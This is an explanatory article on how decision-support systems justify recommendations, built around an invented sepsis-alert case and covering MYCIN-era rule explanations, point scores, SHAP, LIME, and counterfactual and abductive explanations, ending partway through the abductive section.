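# Explainability of model recommendations: how decision-support systems justify their choices, and how to check their reasons against expert reasoning

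## What does it mean for a decision-support system to explain a recommendation?

A decision-support system is software that gives a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. A bank's system might advise a loan officer to refuse an application, and a factory's might advise an engineer to replace a bearing before it fails. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists medical programs that warn of drug allergies, suggest doses and pick out inpatients whose vital signs are getting worse.

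Many decision-support systems now give reasons for their recommendations, in words, highlighted inputs or numbers. The reasons a system states for a recommendation are its rationale. Some systems don't make recommendations. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, describe one for intensive care that predicts how long each patient will need to stay and lets clinicians choose whom to move. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a wider proposal to shift from recommendations towards well-organised information.

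Explaining a recommendation can mean describing what happened inside the software, arguing that the advice is good, or pointing to facts that the reader can look up. A rationale can do one of these while seeming to do all three.

### A sepsis alert on a surgical ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the immune system reacts so strongly to an infection that it damages the body's own organs. According to *Sepsis* (2024) by the World Health Organization (WHO), common signs include a fever or an unusually low temperature, a fast heart rate, difficulty breathing, confusion, low blood pressure and low urine output. Treatment works best when it starts early, but most of these signs have other causes too. The international guideline of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends screening scores that add up abnormal vital signs, but warns against ruling sepsis in or out on any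 single test. A clinician has to weigh the signs together, look for the source of an infection and consider whether something else would explain them.

In this invented case, a 68-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 02:20 her temperature is 38.6 °C, her pulse is 112 and she takes 24 breaths a minute. Her blood pressure is normal. The evening note describes the skin around her wound as red and tender. At 02:30 a nurse who is uneasy about the patient orders a blood test for lactate, a substance that can rise when tissues get too little oxygen. At 02:45, before the result is back, the hospital's system estimates her risk of sepsis within twelve hours at 78%, above the 60% threshold for an alert. The system recommends treating her for probable sepsis, with blood cultures and then antibiotics. Its stated rationale is that fever, a fast pulse and rapid breathing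 two days after bowel surgery, together with a red and tender wound, suggest an infection affecting the whole body. The doctor on night duty has to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

Two pieces of software produced that message. The risk figure came from a trained model, which is a mathematical function. Engineers supplied the records of many past patients, marked with who went on to develop sepsis, and an algorithm adjusted the function's internal numbers until its outputs fitted those outcomes. Nobody wrote a rule that fever raises the risk. AHRQ notes that older systems mostly do use explicit rules written by programmers, such as a warning whenever a doctor prescribes a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy.

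A large language model wrote the sentence about fever and the wound. It is also a trained model, but a far larger one that learned to predict the next word by training on a vast amount of text, so it can write fluently on almost any subject. It received the patient's record and the 78%, and wrote a reason to go with them. In other systems, a single language model reads the record, makes the recommendation and states the reasons.

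Suppose the developers later test the case with counterfactuals, which are changed versions of a case used to see whether the recommendation changes. With normal temperature, pulse and breathing but the lactate order still in the record, the risk is 71% and the system still issues an alert. With the real readings but the order deleted, the risk is 35% and there is no alert. In the past records, staff had tended to order lactate for patients they already suspected of having sepsis. The order had become the model's strongest signal, but the rationale did not mention it.

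### Process, justification and information to check

The developers found an account of the process that led to the alert. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, Miller takes the core of explaining an event to be giving information about its causes. The lactate order caused the alert in the sense that there would have been no alert without it.

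A justification, by contrast, gives grounds for thinking a decision good and need not describe how it was reached. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett on two meanings of "why". The word can refer to a cause, such as the physics that makes planets round, or to a purpose, such as making ball bearings round so that they roll. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which might justify stopping for a pedestrian as lawful and safe without describing how the camera image led to braking.

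On the ward, doctors use a guideline to justify antibiotics. For probable sepsis without shock, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends giving them immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible, it suggests a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely, it suggests withholding them and monitoring the patient closely. The panel rates the certainty of evidence behind all three as very low. Because the advice depends on how likely sepsis is, the doctor needs to know why this is *probable* sepsis rather than the after-effects of an operation, which can also raise temperature and pulse. Miller found that why-questions generally have this contrastive form. The fever does little to distinguish sepsis from the after-effects of an operation. The red wound is more useful because it points to a source of infection.

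The process that produced the alert now differs from the medical justification for antibiotics. The lactate order accounts for the alert, although it is a poor medical reason to give them. The wound is a decent reason, but it had little to do with the alert. The order may still be some evidence, because an experienced nurse's unease often means something. In that case, though, the alert mostly reflects the ward's own suspicion, and a doctor who treats it as a second opinion counts the nurse's worry twice. The doctor would need an account of how the system produced the alert to notice this.

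Systems built on written rules can show the same gap. MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on treating infections, could cite the rule it had applied. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a rule that prescribed two antibiotics together for a dangerous bacterium. The program reported the rule accurately, but the rule left out that doctors combine the drugs because each strengthens the other. A novice would have learned how the program reached its advice but not whether to believe it.

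An explanation can also include information that lets the reader check it. If each item in the rationale links to its place in the record, the doctor can see that the temperature dates from 02:20 and can go and look at the wound. Traceability means that a reader can follow each stated reason back to a rule, a source or an item in the case record. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps a person deciding a single case only so far as it lets that person verify the recommendation. Their example is a maze for which software answers that a way through exists and highlights the path. A person can follow the path in seconds, much faster than solving the maze, and can tell it is wrong if it runs into a wall.

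A sepsis diagnosis is harder to verify than a path through a maze. The doctor can check every reading in the rationale and still not know whether the patient has sepsis, because no reading settles it. Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees and that most medical tasks allow little of it. A failed check doesn't prove the conclusion wrong, either. Even if the highlighted path runs into a wall, the maze may have another way through. Similarly, the patient may still have sepsis even if the temperature in the rationale was someone else's.

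Researchers disagree about how much the process then matters to the person making the decision. Fok and Weld consider the accuracy of a process account largely irrelevant to single decisions, though useful for finding faults in a system. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) similarly holds that trust should rest on output that people can verify, not on authentic reasoning. It proposes formal conditions that a rule must satisfy before a hospital may use it, wherever the rule came from, and speculates that human experts also often make up their reasons afterwards. This position is strongest where the check is complete. Where the check is partial, an unnoticed cause can do harm that reviewing the record will not reveal. For example, the invented system would raise alerts all night on a ward that orders lactate tests for everyone,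 but would raise none for patients with the same fever and the same wound on a ward that seldom orders them.

### Five properties that people confuse

A rationale's plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the recommendation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the now-standard definitions of both terms and criticized many researchers for conflating them. Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader; a sentence that satisfies a first-year doctor may not satisfy a surgeon. Faithfulness comes in degrees and is harder to establish, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore measure it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*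 (2026) points out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that any such check must at least be able to refute the explanation. Rerunning the sepsis case without the lactate order meets this condition, but asking the doctor whether the rationale sounds right does not.

Expert alignment is how far a rationale uses the evidence and inferences that experts in the field consider relevant. In *T-FIX*, a benchmark for such rationales, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring this dimension separately from the other two. Concordance is agreement between the system's recommendation and the experts' decision, whatever the reasons on either side. It is a property of the recommendation and applies to a rationale only indirectly. Consistency is how far recommendations or reasons stay the same when they should. Each use of the term needs to specify what is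 being compared, because it can refer to repeated runs on one case, similar cases, different methods of extracting reasons, or the fit between a rationale and its own recommendation.

Any two of the five can separate. The examples vary the case on the ward.

| The rationale is | but not | Example |
|---|---|---|
| plausible | faithful | Fever and wound convince the doctor; the lactate order triggered the alert. |
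| plausible | expert-aligned | "She looks distressed and has slept badly" convinces her family; clinicians would not rest a sepsis alert on it. |
| plausible | concordant | The rationale convinces a junior doctor; senior colleagues with the same record would look for a blood clot before giving antibiotics. |
| plausible | consistent across runs | The language model blames the wound on one run and the lungs on the next, and both versions read well. |
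| faithful | expert-aligned | "A nurse ordered a lactate test at 02:30" is the true cause and no sign of infection. |
| faithful | concordant | The same true reason accompanies an alert for a man whose lactate test followed a seizure; experts would not treat him for sepsis. |
| faithful | consistent across similar cases | Two patients have the same readings and wounds, but only the one with a lactate order gets an alert, and the rationale correctly names the order. |
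| expert-aligned | concordant | The rationale lists the signs that experts weigh, then supports waiting until morning; experts would treat now. |
| expert-aligned | consistent across explanation methods | One method ranks pulse and temperature first, another breathing and the wound; experts accept both lists as relevant. |
| concordant | consistent across similar cases | The system and the experts both favour antibiotics; with a temperature of 38.5 °C instead of 38.6 °C, the system's recommendation disappears. |

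Researchers worry most about the combination in the first row, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case, at least where faithfulness has legal consequences. A clumsy rationale at least puts the reader on guard. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausibility over faithfulness. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a program that printed the sentence about fever under every alert would be perfectly consistent across runs.

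### Who needs which explanation

Wallis and Shortliffe described four purposes for explanations in a medical advice system. Explanations help builders trace errors, assure users that the reasoning is logical, persuade them to accept unexpected advice, and teach them what they do not know. Persuasion is dangerous when the advice is wrong, because the rationale may read the same as it would for correct advice.

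The doctor on night duty knows medicine, probably knows little about machine learning, and has a few minutes. She needs a short rationale about this patient, with items she can verify, to help her towards appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The clinicians in Hummel and colleagues' project had much the same need. If their system wrongly predicts a short stay for a very sick patient, they must be able to question the prediction and fall back on their own judgement. Doctors also differ in expertise, and Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype let users rate their own from 1 to 10. At level 3, its explanation for kidney stones was too much calcium in the blood, caused by an overactive parathyroid gland. At level 7, it described the cells that break down bone.

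Developers want to know how the system produced the alert, in as much technical detail as possible, because they have to find the lactate order and remove its influence. They can wait hours for an answer that ward staff need in seconds. Auditors and compliance officers look at overall patterns rather than a single alert. They check whether the system misses more cases on some wards than on others, whether it treats groups of patients fairly, and whether the hospital's documentation meets the rules. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches developers and auditors with methods that describe a model's general behaviour, and matches the professional making the decision and the person affected by it with explanations of the individual case.

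The affected person, a patient here or a loan applicant at a bank, usually never sees the system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) divides the roles more finely, separating the people who operate a system from those who decide with its help and from the "decision-subjects" affected by the decision. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused, whether the data were correct, and what would have led to a different answer. The patient wants correct and fair treatment, and reasons in ordinary language that she can question. Dhar and colleagues warn that a hospital that designs its explanations for clinicians can easily leave patients with none.

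## How do systems built on written rules give their reasons?

Nobody wrote the rule that let a lactate order trigger the alert on the surgical ward, so nobody could show it to the doctor. A rule-based system, by contrast, can display the rules it used, so a faithful account of its process is easy to produce. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers learned, largely by studying one program, how much such an account leaves out.

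### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

In the 1970s, a Stanford team built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, using if-then rules obtained from specialists. Under one rule, if a bacterium was round and negative on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory dye test, then it was *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. A certainty factor is how strongly to believe a conclusion if the rule's conditions definitely hold, where 1 means certainty.

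MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity and tested their conditions. If a condition depended on an unknown fact, such as the organism's family, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules. When only the user could supply a fact, MYCIN displayed a question. It also recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for each one, and the condition that caused any rule to fail.

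*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how two commands used this record. WHY moved up the chain from a question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to its grounds. In the paper's sample consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY instead of answering. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's family, and displays the rule that connects the two. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, the rule concludes, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up another level, to a rule that uses the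 family to identify the organism.

The user then asks HOW the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites another rule, which assigned a certainty of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to growth only without oxygen. When the user asks HOW it established the Gram stain, MYCIN cites the user's own answer to question 11.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. In another example, a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus. Only one rule could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule applied only to round organisms. This organism was a rod, so the program had never tried the rule.

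Every reason in these explanations can be traced within the program to a rule or to something the user entered. The explanations are also largely faithful, because MYCIN took them from the record of what it had done. However, the programmers had built their own understanding of the code that ran the rules into the explanation routines, which did not read that code. If someone had changed the code without updating the routines, the explanations could have become wrong.

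### What a faithful trace leaves out

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, could present the rules but could not justify them. One rule advised against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that in 1975 he had understood every word of this rule but not why it was correct. The rule is correct because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice without that information, so nobody had needed to record it.

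The omission matters most when a doctor should break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, stained teeth are the lesser harm, and a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can prescribe tetracycline anyway. A doctor who has only the rule can't make that comparison. Clancey called the missing reason "support knowledge". For rules about the causes of disease, it consists of the causal steps between the rule's condition and its conclusion.

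MYCIN also had no explicit strategy for deciding which possibilities to consider first. Its rule about meningitis in alcoholics checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, and the age condition spared the user a pointless question. A trace printed this condition in the same form as the medical evidence. The program also tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so the only reason it asked about alcoholism before steroids could be that rule 535 came before rule 543.

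The third kind of knowledge Clancey found missing was structure, the categories that connect one rule to another. MYCIN's knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule went straight from a very low white blood cell count to three named bacteria. Clancey filled in the steps between them. A shortage of white cells weakens the immune system, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, which include all three. Someone who knows these steps can also understand the rule about steroids, which weaken the immune system too.

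The specialists may not have consciously followed the steps they left out. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and used, the physicians often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they had clearly not been relying on them. Some justifications were false but still worked as memory aids. Medical students had long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis, but biologists had since discredited that explanation.

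### Putting the missing knowledge into the system

Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored the hierarchy of diseases separately from the strategy for searching it. General instructions called meta-rules controlled the search. One was to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. For bacterial meningitis, the program would look up the causes labelled "unusual" and then ask whether the patient's defences were weak. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) gives an example of the resulting explanations, in which a user asks why it matters whether a patient has recently been in hospital and NEOMYCIN answers that it is completing the picture by looking into her medical history.

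That is a better answer than a rule number, but to make it possible, Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules were for. NEOMYCIN still lacked the support knowledge that would justify each medical rule, as did all the other systems he compared.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) tried to supply the reasons behind a program's advice. Its test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful and poisonous doses are close together. The existing version produced explanations by translating its code into English. For example, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and moved a condition from one list to another. A doctor had to work out that the program was lowering the dose, and could not learn why. Swartout compared such programs to a cook who follows a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

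His solution, XPLAIN, was software that wrote the advice program itself. It drew on a model of medical causes and effects and a separate set of general treatment principles. According to one principle, if a finding adds to a danger the drug also creates, the program should check for it and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN searched its causal model and found two matches, low potassium and high calcium. Like digitalis, each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a life-threatening rhythm. XPLAIN wrote a check for each finding and recorded how it had derived them. When a user asked why the finished program needed a potassium level, the program could retrieve this causal chain. Its answer about calcium was shorter and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

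In XPLAIN, the medical justification was also part of the process. XPLAIN wrote the potassium check only because the causal model linked potassium to the danger. Of these systems, XPLAIN came closest to giving reasons that were both medically sound and faithful to the process, but its justifications extended only as far as the model. The developer supplied any numerical weights it needed, so a user might learn why the dose should fall but not why by a quarter rather than a third. Swartout had also noticed in informal trials that the program's questions sometimes confused people. One person wondered whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady. XPLAIN did not address that kind of confusion.

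Swartout and his colleagues extended the approach in the Explainable Expert System, which compiled its rules from explicit knowledge of the field and of how to reason about it. *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, also covers dialogue, including how the system planned responses and handled follow-up questions.

### Explanation as a separate problem

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that traces of a system's reasoning suit the engineers who maintain it far better than the people who use it, and proposed constructing the explanation separately. Lacave and Díez (2004) describe Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*. The expert system solved the problem as usual and passed clues about its reasoning to a filter, which selected some of them. A separate module then used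 its own knowledge of the field to build a justification around the selected clues.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends the approach by comparing it to how human experts explain their decisions. Experts often cannot remember every step they took, so they combine what they remember with textbook knowledge. Wick also suggests that if a system's method is too complicated for a user, the explanation could describe a simpler one instead. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further. Their tool for explaining how to machine a part did not use the record of how the software had produced the plan. Instead, it reconstructed "possible lines of reasoning" that might justify the plan.

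Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic that works against *E. coli* because a patient with meningitis is an alcoholic. A separate explanation module finds that the patient also has a very low white cell count, and it explains the choice by weakened immunity and the bacteria that normally live in the body. This explanation is clearer than the rule about alcoholism, and it is medically sound. Then the laboratory reports that the blood count belonged to someone else. The doctor would expect the recommendation to change, but it stays the same because it never depended on the count. If the entry about alcoholism is also wrong, the explanation has given the doctor no reason to check it.

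A reconstructed explanation loses more faithfulness when it doesn't have to follow the system's original reasoning closely. REX at least started from clues about that reasoning. The loss matters less to a machinist who can judge a production plan on its merits than to a doctor who can check only part of a diagnosis. Reconstruction can still help test a recommendation. Wick notes that trying to justify a rule learned from experience may reveal exceptions that the learning system missed. But a reconstruction can mislead if it is presented as an account of how the system reached its answer, as can the rationales that language models write after answering.

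Few of these ideas reached everyday software. Lacave and Díez found in 2004 that most expert systems of the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

### Guideline matching and point scores

Hospitals still use systems built on written rules. A guideline-matching tool compares a patient's record with the conditions in a clinical guideline and displays the recommendation that applies. To explain the recommendation, it can list the matching facts and link to the relevant passage, which may also give the supporting evidence. Clinicians can therefore review the basis of a recommendation themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration considers whether they can do this when it decides which software to regulate as a medical device.

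A link to a guideline can hide a judgement. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign advises giving antibiotics immediately for *probable* sepsis, so software needs some way to decide what counts as probable. If the doctor enters that judgement, the tool returns it with a citation attached. If the developers define probable sepsis as, say, a fever, a fast pulse and a recorded wound infection, they have made the crucial judgement, although the tool cites the guideline. To make the rationale traceable, they would have to show their definition as well.

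A rule and its citation can also stop matching. Swartout warned that when programmers store explanations as ready-made text, they can change the code without changing the text, or the reverse. The same can happen when a guideline changes and a hospital updates the link but not the rule. Missing data can also leave a decision unexplained. MYCIN prompted users for facts it needed, but a tool that reads only coded entries may miss a red wound described in a nurse's note. It then gives no alert and usually doesn't explain why.

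Point scores are simpler still. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which British hospitals use to detect patients who are getting worse, assigns points for abnormal vital signs. The woman on the surgical ward would get one point for her temperature of 38.6 °C, two for her pulse of 112 and two for taking 24 breaths a minute. If she is alert and has a normal oxygen level without extra oxygen, her total is five, the threshold for an urgent review. Anyone can trace each point to a reading and redo the sum. At 38.0 °C she would have had four points, below the threshold.

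The sum fully explains how the score reached its result, but it gives little medical justification. It does not distinguish an infection from the after-effects of surgery. A patient with new confusion and a pulse of 112 would also score five, though the problem might be very different. A score that only adds points also cannot make exceptions. One of MYCIN's rules treated a certain rash as a sign of *Neisseria* unless the patient had leukaemia, which could explain the rash, but an additive score would count the rash the same either way.

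Lenders use point scores too, but to explain a refusal they must also choose whether to compare the applicant's points with the maximum or with the average. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points out of 60 for payment record and 5 out of 50 for length of credit history, while the average applicant gets 50 and 15. The applicant falls short of the maximum by 40 points on payment record and 45 on credit history, but short of the average by 30 and 10. Both calculations are correct, but the lender would give the short credit history as the main reason using the first and the payment record using the second.

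## How are reasons extracted from a statistical model?

A lender using a point score has to choose what to compare an applicant with, but can see the points. The model behind the sepsis alert has only internal numbers that mean nothing to a doctor on their own. Developers can work out reasons afterwards by giving the model altered cases and recording how its output changes. Researchers call these reasons post hoc explanations. Developers can instead train a model in a form that people can read from the start.

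### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share of the output. These shares are hard to assign when the inputs interact. Suppose a sepsis model much simpler than the ward's has only two inputs, high lactate and a fast heart rate. It puts the risk at 10% for a patient with neither sign, 30% with high lactate alone, 20% with a fast heart rate alone, and 60% with both. The risk with both signs is 50 percentage points higher than with neither, and a feature attribution has to divide those points between the lactate and the heart rate.

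The answer depends on which sign comes first. If the lactate does, it adds 20 points and the heart rate then adds 30. If the heart rate does, it adds 10 points and the lactate then adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives the lactate 30 points and the heart rate 20, which sum to the 50-point rise. These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. For any number of inputs, the share of input $i$ is

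$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The bracket is the amount $i$ adds to the output when it joins $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, both fractions are one half, so the lactate's contribution is ½(30 − 10) + ½(60 − 20) = 30.

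*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses results from game theory to show that only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and its starting value. An absent input must get nothing. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall.

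Those conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but a doctor may want to know how much the patient's risk would fall if her lactate were normal. It would fall by 40 points, not lactate's 30-point share, because 20 of the 50 points arise only when both signs are present, and the Shapley values split those 20 equally. The doctor can't calculate the 40-point drop from the two shares alone.

### What counts as an absent input

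In the example, a missing sign counted as normal. Real models usually cannot run with missing inputs, so someone has to choose values to fill them. SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known inputs. Software often estimates this by filling the missing inputs with values from a background set of other patients. It also samples groups of inputs, because the exact formula needs an output for every possible group, and 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Many versions treat the inputs as independent, which can pair one patient's very low blood pressure with another's normal pulse.

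The choice of baseline can change the reasons even when the patient and the model stay the same. Suppose the hospital compares the patient with someone just out of surgery, who has a fast heart rate and normal lactate. The starting value is now 20%, the lactate gets all 40 points of the rise, and the heart rate gets none. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how such choices produce many different Shapley values for one prediction, even though the formula has a unique solution once the choices are fixed. Two background sets can therefore define different quantities rather than give better and worse estimates of the same one, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out.

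Correlated inputs make the choice harder. Software can fill the blanks using only patients who resemble this one on the known inputs, which avoids impossible combinations. But then an input that the model ignores may get a share because it predicts one that the model uses. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, partly on fraud cases from the company Feedzai. It found that the version that preserves correlations spread the shares over many inputs and reflected patterns in the data rather than the model's behaviour. None of the eight made case reviewers reliably more accurate. A developer looking for the lactate order would probably prefer a version that breaks the correlations, even though it runs the model on some patients who could not exist.

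SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a chosen baseline among the model's inputs. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example from a heart disease model. For one patient, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 15 points and the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised it by 14. All the inputs together put the patient's predicted risk 19 points below the average patient's. They warn that the average patient may not resemble a typical clinical case, and that SHAP can assign a large share to an input that stands in for something the model never received. The lactate order on the ward is one such input. SHAP might well rank it first, but developers would have to talk to the nurses to find out what it stood for.

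A share is also a poor guide to how the prediction would change if the input changed. If a model's predicted risk climbs with age until 70 and then falls slightly, an 80-year-old compared with a 40-year-old gets a positive share for age, yet one more year would lower the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for SHAP and similar methods. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as with neural networks, users cannot in general do better than guessing when they infer from the attributions how the output responds to changes near the case. This is because the shares have to account for the whole distance to the baseline, so they depend on the model's behaviour far from the patient. Even a share of zero does not show that a feature has no effect, although a study of clinical trials cited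 in the paper interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many changed cases.

### A simple model fitted around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It runs the original model on each copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it fits a short weighted sum to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

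$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches the original model $f$ on the altered copies, $\pi_x$ is the weight for closeness to the case $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

The choice of weights changes the scores in the two-sign model. If the patient herself counts four times, each copy with one sign removed counts twice, and the copy with both removed counts once, the best-fitting sum gives lactate about 33 points and heart rate about 23. With equal weights it gives 30 and 20, the same as the Shapley values, but predicts a risk of 55% for the patient instead of the model's 60%. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this kind of fit reproduce Shapley values exactly,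 and one version of SHAP uses them, while LIME's weights are a rule of thumb.

LIME can be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always in the atheism group. LIME is less useful to a doctor with one patient. It estimates which parts of the case matter to the model by making small changes to the case, and if the model is highly nonlinear even within that small range, no weighted sum will describe it well. The software can measure how well the sum fits and display the result. Developers who use LIME or SHAP also face unstable explanations. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining a model can change the top-ranked reason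 when inputs are correlated.

### The smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a model's inputs that alters its output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by a model's decision. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. Software can search for this change just by running the model, though some access to the model's internals makes the search more efficient.

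Which change to the inputs counts as smallest, and therefore what advice a person gets, can depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a result slightly above the mean. The researchers looked for the smallest change that would have made the prediction exactly average. Measured in raw units, this was a drop in grade average to 1.5, with almost the same exam score. After they scaled each input by how much it usually varies, it was a drop in exam score to 34, with the grade average unchanged. For another student, the raw measure produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. For some Black students, the smallest change included changing their race to white,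 which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

Many counterfactual methods have followed, and they differ widely in how many inputs they change. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a new method altered an average of about two inputs per case, while the Wachter method altered about 62. A list of 62 changes is too long to use at a bedside, but even a short list may not make medical sense. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) notes that an altered heart tracing can change the model's output and still look like nothing a clinician would recognise.

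Counterfactual explanations identify changes to the inputs that would have changed the model's output, but not what the person should do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this leaves out how to bring those changes about. An applicant who changes jobs to reach £45,000 also resets the number of years with the current employer, which may be another input, so the bank may refuse again. Predicting the result of an action requires knowing how the inputs affect each other in the world. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, showed that without the true causal equations nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will succeed. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, arguing that a person checking the record for mistakes doesn't need them, since a mistyped income can be wrong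 by itself. That seems right for contesting a decision, but much less so for planning the next application or for treating a patient, who isn't treated by lowering a lab value on paper.

### A set of inputs that guarantees the output

An abductive explanation is a set of the patient's inputs that is enough to fix the output, whatever values the others take, rather than a set of changes that would alter it. The set must be minimal, so that dropping any member would break the guarantee. Suppose the two-sign model raises an alert at a risk of 25%. High lactate is then a full explanation by itself, because it puts the risk at 30% or 60%, depending on the heart rate. At a threshold of 60%, the explanation needs both signs. At 15%, either sign is enough, so the patient has two separate abductive explanations, although both readings would have to be normal for the alert to disappear.

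Software can find a set of input values that guarantees the output by starting with every input fixed and releasing them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any combination of values for the released inputs could change the output, and if so, it fixes that input again. The result is exact, unlike LIME's weighted sum, which is an approximation. However, the check can be slow for large models, and it covers every combination of values, including ones no patient has.

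Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, used these explanations to compare models with clinicians. They call a combination of symptoms critical if it is enough on its own for a clinician to make a diagnosis. Under their strict standard, a model is aligned on a patient with a critical combination if it makes the diagnosis and all its abductive explanations include that combination. They tested three models on data about 569 breast tumours and 303 heart patients, with all inputs converted to yes or no. The models were a small neural network, a logistic regression and a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent. A third dataset, on mental health treatment among 1,242 technology workers, yielded a critical combination that covered only 16 people, and they did not analyse that dataset further.

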